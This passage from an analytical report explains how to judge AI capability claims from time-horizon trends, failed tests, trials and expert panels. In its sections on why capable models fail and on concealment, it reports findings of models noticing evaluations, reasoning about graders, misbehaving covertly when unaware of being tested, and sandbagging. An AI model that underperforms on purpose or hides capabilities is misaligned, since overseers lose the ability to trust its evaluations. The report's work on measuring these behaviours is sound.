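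Reports that existing models have hacked into real companies support the claim that the example system could break into some companies. They are much weaker evidence for the claim about 30-day campaigns, which requires the system to succeed against at least half of a group of well-defended targets.

### How METR measures time horizons

Many forecasts of what AI will be able to do start from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times,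 and METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

The forecasting essay *AI and Biological Risk* notes that the 80% horizon has historically been about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to b = 1. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would complete 4-hour tasks 80% of the time. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

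A 16-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about 50% of the time on tasks that take METR's human testers 16 hours, not that it works alone for 16 hours. It also doesn't mean that the model can replace two days of an employee's work, because the testers start each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would. The 50% is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. Running more copies would not help with the tasks it always fails.

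| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's January 2026 update, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting that limits how extreme a fitted curve can be. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut equals about a third of a doubling, so the trend barely changes, but the January figures for recent models are somewhat too high.

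The larger problem is that METR has been running out of hard tasks. Its January suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other times are estimates. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do most of it. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

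*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update METR published in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

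### From 16 hours to a working month

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. If the best model's 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the date when some model reaches a 167-hour horizon depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time needed | Date reached |
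|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January fit to models since 2024 | 300 days | March 2027 |
| 131 days | METR's January fit to models since 2023 | 440 days | July 2027 |
| 207 days | Close to the seven-month trend since 2019 | 700 days | April 2028 |

Two assessors might rate the claim that some model will reach 167 hours by the end of 2027 differently. One who gives the three doubling times weights of 50%, 25% and 25% will rate it at 75% (likely). Another, who trusts the long-run trend and uses weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, will rate it at 40% (unlikely). If the deadline is the end of June 2027, their ratings are 50% and 10%. Their ratings differ only because they expect a different past period's trend to continue, since both accept the same measurements.

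Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came out soon after, and by March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

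The case for the 89-day figure is that recent models come from current training methods. But *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes some of the fast growth to a rise in the share of computing used for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful outputs), which cannot continue for long.

Other evidence supports a speed-up. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But the index covers tasks that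 are easy to check and may overstate the real gain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a statistical reason to doubt the fastest rate. It re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so a trend line fitted to those years includes some easy doublings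 that won't recur.

The models in the table released after this period provide a rough check. Horizons rose from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 113 days, or every 130 days if the March correction lowered the later figure by the full 20%. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of tasks, finds a similar doubling time of 4.8 months. It also puts Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, about three times METR's estimate, so the growth rate seems to depend less on the choice of tasks than the horizon estimates themselves do.

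A doubling time of four to five months would bring a working month (167 hours) within reach in the second half of 2027. The starting point is as uncertain as the rate, though. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, which is more than the increase from 16 hours to 167. A reasonable rating for reaching a working month by the end of 2027 is 70% (likely), but confidence in it is low because almost all of the increase lies above the range that METR could measure reliably.

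This rating is about when models might reach a certain level on tasks like METR's. The example system is already assumed to work at the level of a skilled professional, so the trend is no reason to raise or lower a rating of what it could do.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are too unrealistic to show much about real work, and lists differences that METR itself acknowledged. None of the tasks involves other agents that cooperate or compete, few require the model to conserve a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. These differences all matter for a threat assessment, because an intruder in a company network faces defenders who respond, has limited money, and may lose all access after one careless step.

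OpenAI's November report gives success rates on real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such figures with benchmark forecasts. It puts the 80% horizon in real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The models' general benchmark scores imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap arises because METR uses testers who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times. Part of the remainder may be error in the benchmark horizons, which are estimated rather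 than measured directly.

Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than forecast. OpenAI's percentages suggest that this depends on the success rate required. If the two groups of tasks are treated as 3 and 6 hours long, the curve above gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is one doubling every five months, close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes, because success fell off less steeply with task length in October than in March. The calculation is crude, with just two data points per month, but it fits Naam's figure of 16 minutes.

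If this pattern is real, agents are quickly getting better at succeeding occasionally, but their reliability is improving slowly. Occasional success is enough for an attacker who can try again, while a system that has to keep itself running for weeks without help probably needs reliability. A single benchmark trend could therefore be a fair measure of the threat from attackers but overstate the threat from self-sustaining systems.

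Proxy tasks also measure judgement poorly. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR had earlier found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

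A model with good test scores may not help its users. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* cites a finding that early-2025 models slowed experienced developers by 19%. The figure is out of date because those models are far behind today's, but it supports keeping human help as a separate condition in a claim.

### Whether general ability predicts dangerous skills

Assessors often have no proxy task close to the dangerous one, only a measure of general ability. The argument for using that measure is that hacking, copying software between computers and designing experiments all depend on planning, coding and recovering from errors, so a model that improves at these skills should also improve at the dangerous tasks.

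*AI and Biological Risk* predicted that AI would be able to help experts develop new biological weapons by late 2026, partly because METR's trend implied that models would by then complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The essay calls such measures "at best very weak proxies" for biological skills. It also predicted that models would complete eight-hour software tasks 50% of the time around April 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours at that success rate in February. The software forecast was therefore slightly slow, but its approximate accuracy doesn't show that the biological inference was right.

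Opponents of this reasoning hold that AI has no equivalent of IQ. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise in a general factor called g. AI skills, by contrast, have come in an order that few people expected. Computers mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and language models wrote fluent essays while still miscounting the letters in a word. If skills have no reliable order, no general score can show when a dangerous one will appear, and nobody should count on knowing in advance.

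Defenders reply that scores on different tests correlate across language models, perhaps more strongly than in people. Some of those correlations may be inflated because the samples include several versions of the same underlying model. Correlation also does not show that two skills will reach a given threshold at the same time, since both can improve for years while one stays far behind the other.

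The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which offers some evidence for a general factor. Naam reports that among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A ten-point lead would suggest a horizon about four times as long. But almost all AI skills have improved since 2019, and any two quantities that rise over the same years will correlate, even if neither helps to predict the other in models of the same age.

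Comparing models of similar age avoids this problem. In 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of only 39 minutes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 90 for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. The forum commenter tdko had expected better because the model was otherwise so good. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI in November 2026 but was three points behind it on the index of another firm, Artificial Analysis.

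Differences between kinds of work are larger. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. These tasks all belong to the same profession, although differences in their length may explain some of the gap. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR studied a wider range of tasks, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

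The evidence supports a general trend across skills, but not a single threshold that applies to all of them. If the horizon for one skill is a hundredth of the horizon for software, that skill is 6.6 doublings behind. Even if both horizons double every 131 days, the skill lags by about 870 days. An assessor who relied on the software trend could therefore predict correctly that a dangerous skill is coming but get the date wrong by more than two years.

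A strong general factor would not be reassuring either, because the more closely dangerous skills improve together, the less likely a minor one is to appear early enough to serve as a warning. Where tests in the domain itself exist, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, they are better evidence than a general score.

### How much confidence each inference can carry

The following limits on the confidence level are a working rule for the ratings of the example system.

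| Inference | Highest confidence level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | High | A weaker system did the same task repeatedly under conditions at least as hard, and the specification gives the new system every skill and resource the task needs |
| Lower bound with one premise inferred | Moderate | For example, the target's defences may have improved since |
| Extrapolation | Moderate | The prediction is within one doubling of the range that tests measure well |
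| Longer extrapolation | Low | None |
| Proxy task to real task | Moderate | Someone has compared results on both in the same domain |
| Proxy task without such a comparison | Low | None |
| General score to a particular dangerous skill | Low | None |

The limit of one doubling reflects the size of the measurement error. In METR's January figures, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, so even a model within the measured range could have a true horizon more than double the reported one.

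A judgement that depends on several inferences can have no more confidence than the weakest of them allows. For example, the claim that some model will complete month-long research projects in a real laboratory at least half the time by the end of 2027 requires extrapolating over more than three doublings, then inferring performance on real tasks from performance on test tasks. OpenAI's figures would allow moderate confidence in the second inference, but the extrapolation limits confidence in the whole judgement to low. The claim's likelihood should also be below the 70% for test tasks, because the agents' 50% horizon in real work was only a little over two hours in October 2026.

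## What failed and missing tests show

A lower bound starts from something a weaker system did. Test reports also record many things models tried and failed to do, and developers rely on those failures when they argue that a model is safe to release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an association of AI developers, describes a common form of the argument. Experts identify a skill that an attacker lacks and would need to cause serious harm, such as laboratory technique for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer tests whether the model can supply that skill. If it can't, the developer concludes that the obstacle remains and the risk is low.

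That conclusion depends on how well the test was run. A model may fail because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it too little time, left out a tool it needed or explained the task badly.

Failed tests matter even less for a system that nobody has built. A current model's failure only leaves the assessor without a lower bound for that task, and doesn't limit what a more capable system could do. A failure counts directly against a claim about the example system if the system that failed is at least as capable and as well equipped, which in practice would mean a prototype.

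### How far a failure should lower a rating

The power of a test is the chance that it reveals a capability in a system that has it. If 50 of 100 systems have a capability, a test with a power of 60% reveals it in 30 of them and misses it in 20. The 50 systems without the capability also fail. Of the 70 systems that fail, 20 are capable, so an assessor who began at 50% should still give a system that failed a 29% chance of having the capability. With a power of 90%, the test misses only 5 capable systems, and that chance falls to 5 in 55, or 9%.

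In general, if p is the probability before the test and s is the power, the probability after a failure is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

| Probability before the test | After failing a test with 30% power | 60% power | 90% power | 99% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 47% | 8% |

If an assessor is 90% sure that a system has a skill, and the system then fails a test that systems with the skill pass 90% of the time, the assessor should still think the system is about as likely as not to have the skill.

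These figures assume that a system without the capability never passes. Real tests sometimes break this assumption. When GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 100% on a hacking benchmark, the company worried that the answers might have been in the training data (contamination) and built a new set of problems. False positives make a pass much weaker evidence but hardly change what a failure tells us. If incapable systems pass the 60% test one time in ten, the probability that the system has the capability is 31% instead of 29% after a failure, and 86% instead of 100% after a pass.

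A second failure is further evidence only if it has a separate cause. Failing two independent tests with 60% power lowers the probability from 50% to 14%. If the model failed both times because the testers imposed the same time limit, the probability stays at 29%, its level after the first failure.

The number of attempts also limits what a failure can show. If a system fails n independent attempts in a row, the highest true success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

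1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system fails all ten of its attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%, because a system that succeeds 26% of the time will fail ten times in a row in about one series out of twenty. After 100 consecutive failures, the bound is 3%. Ruling out a success rate of 0.1% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 consecutive failures, and a rate that low can still matter when many copies of the system attempt the task.

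Whether ten attempts are enough depends on the claim being tested. The claim about 30-day hacking campaigns requires the example system to succeed in at least half of them. A system that met this standard would have at most about a 0.1% chance of failing ten independent campaigns in a row, so ten failures under the stated conditions would come close to refuting the claim. They would not rule out a 10% success rate, since a system with that rate would fail all ten campaigns about 35% of the time.

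### Why capable models fail

The clearest measurements concern token budgets. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap the number a model may use on each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. No model it tested succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 20 million could not have detected this ability, however skilled the model.

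Token limits affect long tasks most, because these use the most tokens, and long tasks are often the ones that matter in a threat assessment. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed 50 million. On software tasks, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased success rates by about 25%.

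Testing with larger budgets may keep revealing more capability. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the budget grew by the same factor, with no plateau. A system that fails at any tested budget may therefore still succeed at a larger one. Working together, the example system's copies can probably put far more work into one task than a tester would pay for.

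Missing tools and refusals have a similar effect. OpenAI describes Astra's hacking ability as what the model can do "with the right tools and access". Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Tests of the public version would therefore mostly measure its refusals, not its skill. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to separate the two. It also notes that tests of an early version may be uninformative if the model has yet to be trained further. Weak elicitation can hide an ability that the finished model will readily show.

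A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for signs of it in the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 wrote before answering. Over one stretch of training meant to improve capabilities, before any safety training, the share of samples in which the model remarked that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

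The 20.6% figure comes from alignment tests, which measure propensity. OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, reports that such remarks stayed at zero on capability tests. The rise is therefore not direct evidence that capability tests have lost power. But on both kinds of test, the model reasoned more about graders and oversight in general, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

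There is also evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Apollo's work, Hobbhahn (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model misbehaved covertly more often when they removed its remarks about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such remarks. Hobbhahn thinks that evaluations now give "much lower signal", and asks how far anyone can trust the roughly 80% of samples in which the model doesn't mention a test. The question is fair, since a model can presumably notice a test without writing that down, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

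Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would directly reduce a capability test's power. OpenAI recorded it in 10.8% of the finished o3's samples in one test that gave the model a reason to score badly.

Together, these results suggest that a quick test of a public model has low power for long or dangerous tasks, but they don't give a general figure. To estimate the power of a particular test, an assessor needs a system known to have the capability. One practical method is to run a quick version of the test on models that have already passed the full version and count how many fail.

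### A trial that found no clear effect

Trials with human participants raise the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. About half, chosen at random, could use leading models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. To complete the core series of tasks, they had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus.

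Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, having no effect, or multiplying it by about 2.6. It would be wrong to conclude from this result that AI does not help novices.

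The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

These figures are statistical powers, so the earlier formula applies. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the odds or has no effect, and learns only that the trial found no significant difference. The probability of a doubling falls from 50% to about 39%. If the alternative to no effect is a tripling, its probability falls from 50% to about 21%. Using the exact counts would lower both probabilities somewhat further, because the group with AI did slightly worse.

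Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison. It still makes a very large average benefit unlikely, even though the main result was inconclusive.

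The bound applies to beginners using mid-2025 models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. An expert might get far more help from a 2026 model, and the paper warns against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

### Reading silence as concealment

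Assessors who know that capable systems can fail tests may overcorrect and treat each failure as a sign that the system is hiding something. US intelligence agencies made this mistake about Iraq. In their joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (October 2002), they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most agencies thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

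*Key Judgments* (King, 2003), a member of Congress's reprint of the declassified text, includes the agencies' confidence levels. It lists the sentence "We are not detecting portions of these weapons programs" under "High Confidence." That sentence can be true only if the programmes exist, but it also implies that searches for them may find nothing, so no unsuccessful search could have counted against it.

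After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, investigators found no biological weapons stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential commission's 2005 report, explains how the intelligence agencies got this wrong. It was reasonable for them to start by assuming that Iraq had weapons, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the past and, after the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that it had hidden a nuclear programme much larger than they had estimated. But analysts came to hold this assumption so firmly that they required proof that Iraq did not have weapons. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

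The commission's main example is a set of aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story". They counted even evidence against the centrifuge theory as support for it, so the theory "almost could not be disproved".

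Other errors made the case look stronger. The agencies more than doubled their satellite photography of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but analysts did not know how much it had increased, so they mistook more pictures of activity for more activity. Testers who raise their token budgets can make a similar mistake if they assume that newly revealed abilities mean the models have improved. One analyst also told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons was "built on" confidence about biological ones, and most of the biological evidence came from a single source who had invented it.

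The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question, writing that Iraq might be pursuing a full weapons programme but that the evidence was inadequate to conclude that it was. It also declined to predict when Iraq could have a weapon. Its use of "might" is close to how Sherman Kent wanted analysts to use "possible".

If a test has no false positives, a failure can't raise the probability that a system has the capability, even if the system might be hiding it. A system without the capability always fails such a test, and a system with it can't fail more often than that. At most, the failure leaves the probability unchanged, which happens if a capable system would certainly have hidden the capability.

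The mistake is easy to make because a failed test can make it more likely that a system is hiding a skill, while making it less likely that the system has the skill at all. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance that a system lacks a skill, 40% that it has the skill and will try to show it, and 10% that it has the skill and will hide it. The test reveals the skill in 90% of the systems that try to show it and in none of those that hide it.

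| Possibility | Before the test | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the skill | 50% | 78% |
| Has it and tries | 40% | 6% |
| Has it and hides it | 10% | 16% |

The probability that the system is hiding the skill rises from 10% to 16%, but the total probability that it has the skill falls from 50% to 22%. Further failures would never lower that total below about 17%, because a system that hides the skill fails the test just as one that lacks it does. An assessor would need a different kind of evidence to lower it further.

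A dispute like the one over the tubes could happen with AI. In one alignment test, reasoning about graders and oversight appeared in 54.9% of o3's samples at the end of capability training and in 2.7% at release. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. OpenAI suggests that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned to stop writing its suspicions down. A critic who treats the earlier high figure as proof of scheming and the later low figure as proof of better concealment has a theory that no result could disprove. OpenAI leaves the question open and is working on ways to tell the two explanations apart.

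Concealment is still a legitimate hypothesis, as it was in Iraq. To keep it testable, the assessor should give it a probability before the test and write down at least one result that would lower that probability. If no such result exists, the assessor should list concealment as an assumption, not as evidence.

The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a foreign-policy research institute, disputed the commission's account, arguing that the agencies had the same management and methods from 1998 to 2001, when their estimates were more cautious and more accurate. Poor method alone therefore can't explain the sudden certainty of 2002. The commission found no evidence of political pressure, but Carnegie replied that the commission apparently hadn't questioned any senior official outside the agencies. This objection seems fair, and it matters for AI companies too, because the people who rate a model often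 work for those who want to release it.

The commission did identify one pressure on analysts, who leaned towards the worst case because they knew American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. That may be sensible when deciding whether soldiers need protective suits. The agencies' mistake was to publish the result as an estimate of what Iraq had, without telling readers that it leaned towards the worst case.

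### What "cannot rule out" means

AI developers face the same choice between estimating and preparing for the worst, and OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, address it by allowing precautionary grades. The framework has two relevant levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the first model that the company "treated as" High was GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. OpenAI gave it that grade as a precaution. Treating a model as High means applying the safeguards for that level, which the company can do without believing that the model has probably reached it.

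A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, after further tests, including expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system, the company said it believed Astra met the threshold.

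The August statement is compatible with almost any probability. If OpenAI's private estimate was 10% on 7 August and 90% on 1 September, the evidence gathered in between must have been 81 times as likely if Astra had the capability as if it lacked it. If the estimate started at 60%, the evidence needed to be only 6 times as likely. Outsiders can't tell whether the later tests overturned the company's view or confirmed what it already suspected.

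Part of the difficulty is that the threshold has no success rate, budget or time limit, and leaves "many" and "hardened" undefined. A vague claim is hard to rule out because it is usually true on some reading.

"Cannot rule out" makes more sense as a decision rule. Suppose that precautions cost C, and that they would prevent a loss L if the model has the capability. They are worth taking when the probability p of the capability satisfies

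p > C / L

If the precautions cost $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, they are worthwhile at any probability above 1%. A developer could then think it very unlikely (5%) that a model has reached Critical and still be right to treat it as Critical.

The same rule explains why failed tests rarely justify removing precautions. In this example, a developer who starts at 50% would need a failure on a test with about 99% power to get down to 1%. A failure on the test with 60% power leaves 29%, far above the line. Five failures on tests with 60% power would bring the figure down to roughly 1%, but only if the failures were independent.

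A precautionary grade also can't be scored as a forecast, because "cannot rule out" is correct whether or not the model turns out to have the capability. Astra's later designation therefore doesn't show that the August statement was a good prediction, or that the next model given the same wording will probably reach the threshold.

News coverage can also blur the distinction between a model's capability and the risk it poses. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk, but OpenAI's designation was about capability. The company concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model, which it did two days later.

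An assessor can avoid these confusions by stating the probability and the decision separately. For a model that has failed the 60% test, the entry might read: "There is a 29% chance (unlikely) that the model can do this. We have low confidence in this judgement because the test had a small budget." The recommendation would follow in its own paragraph: "The developer should apply the precautions for a capable model because they are worthwhile at any probability above 1%." A better test could change the probability or the confidence rating without changing the recommendation, and cheaper precautions could lower the 1% threshold without any new evidence about the model.

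## Expert judgement and the representation of ignorance

An assessor who has neither a weaker system's record nor an informative test must rely mainly on expert opinion. The rating of the software project already depends on two such opinions, both from one assessor. A panel can usually do better than one person. However, forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record, and a panel's single figure can hide how little its members know.

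### Asking several people

Elicitation is the organised questioning of experts. The organiser defines the question, and each expert answers it alone, giving a probability and the reasons for it. The experts then read one another's reasons, often without names attached, and revise their answers before the organiser pools them. They work alone at first because the first or most senior speaker in a meeting can sway everyone else, and ten answers that copy one person's contain little more information than one.

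Defining the question is difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *Introducing LEAP*, its members include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and FRI first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But the question had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, as the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

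An expert's probability of rapid progress can differ a lot from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 36%. FRI corrected its report but defended the question, because it can score a prediction about the panel's votes, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but it doesn't justify leaving out the direct question, which titotal recommends asking as well. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the original question.

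Wording can matter far more than this. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), cites an earlier FRI survey on existential risk in which different wording changed the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000. Organisers can check for such effects by asking the question in two forms. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes a survey that asked half of its respondents how likely a milestone was by a given year, and the other half for the year by which the milestone would reach a given probability. For the software project, an organiser could ask half of the panel how likely the copies are to finish at least 50% of such projects, and the other half what share they expect the copies to finish.

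Experts exchange reasons partly to find out whether they are estimating the same thing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted AI results for 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, was 62%, but the actual best was 82%. Many respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Their forecasts were therefore partly about what companies would publish, and an assessor who wanted to know only how well AI could hack would have had to ask them to ignore this.

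The simplest way to pool the final answers is to take the median. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But a bigger panel is not always better. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs scored almost as well as ten professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 programs did much worse.

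The choice of pooling rule matters most when experts are far apart. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The average is 12.6%. Logarithmic pooling, a common alternative, multiplies the experts' odds and takes a root. For two experts with equal weight it is

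p / (1 − p) = √[ p₁ / (1 − p₁) × p₂ / (1 − p₂) ]

This gives 1.8%, a seventh of the average. Averaging lets the concerned group dominate, while logarithmic pooling gives the sceptics' very low figure much more influence. If the sceptics had said exactly zero, the logarithmic pool would be zero whatever the others thought. Neither figure is obviously right, so a careful organiser reports the spread of answers beside the pooled one. *Introducing LEAP*, for instance, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The top quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the bottom quarter gave at most 30%.

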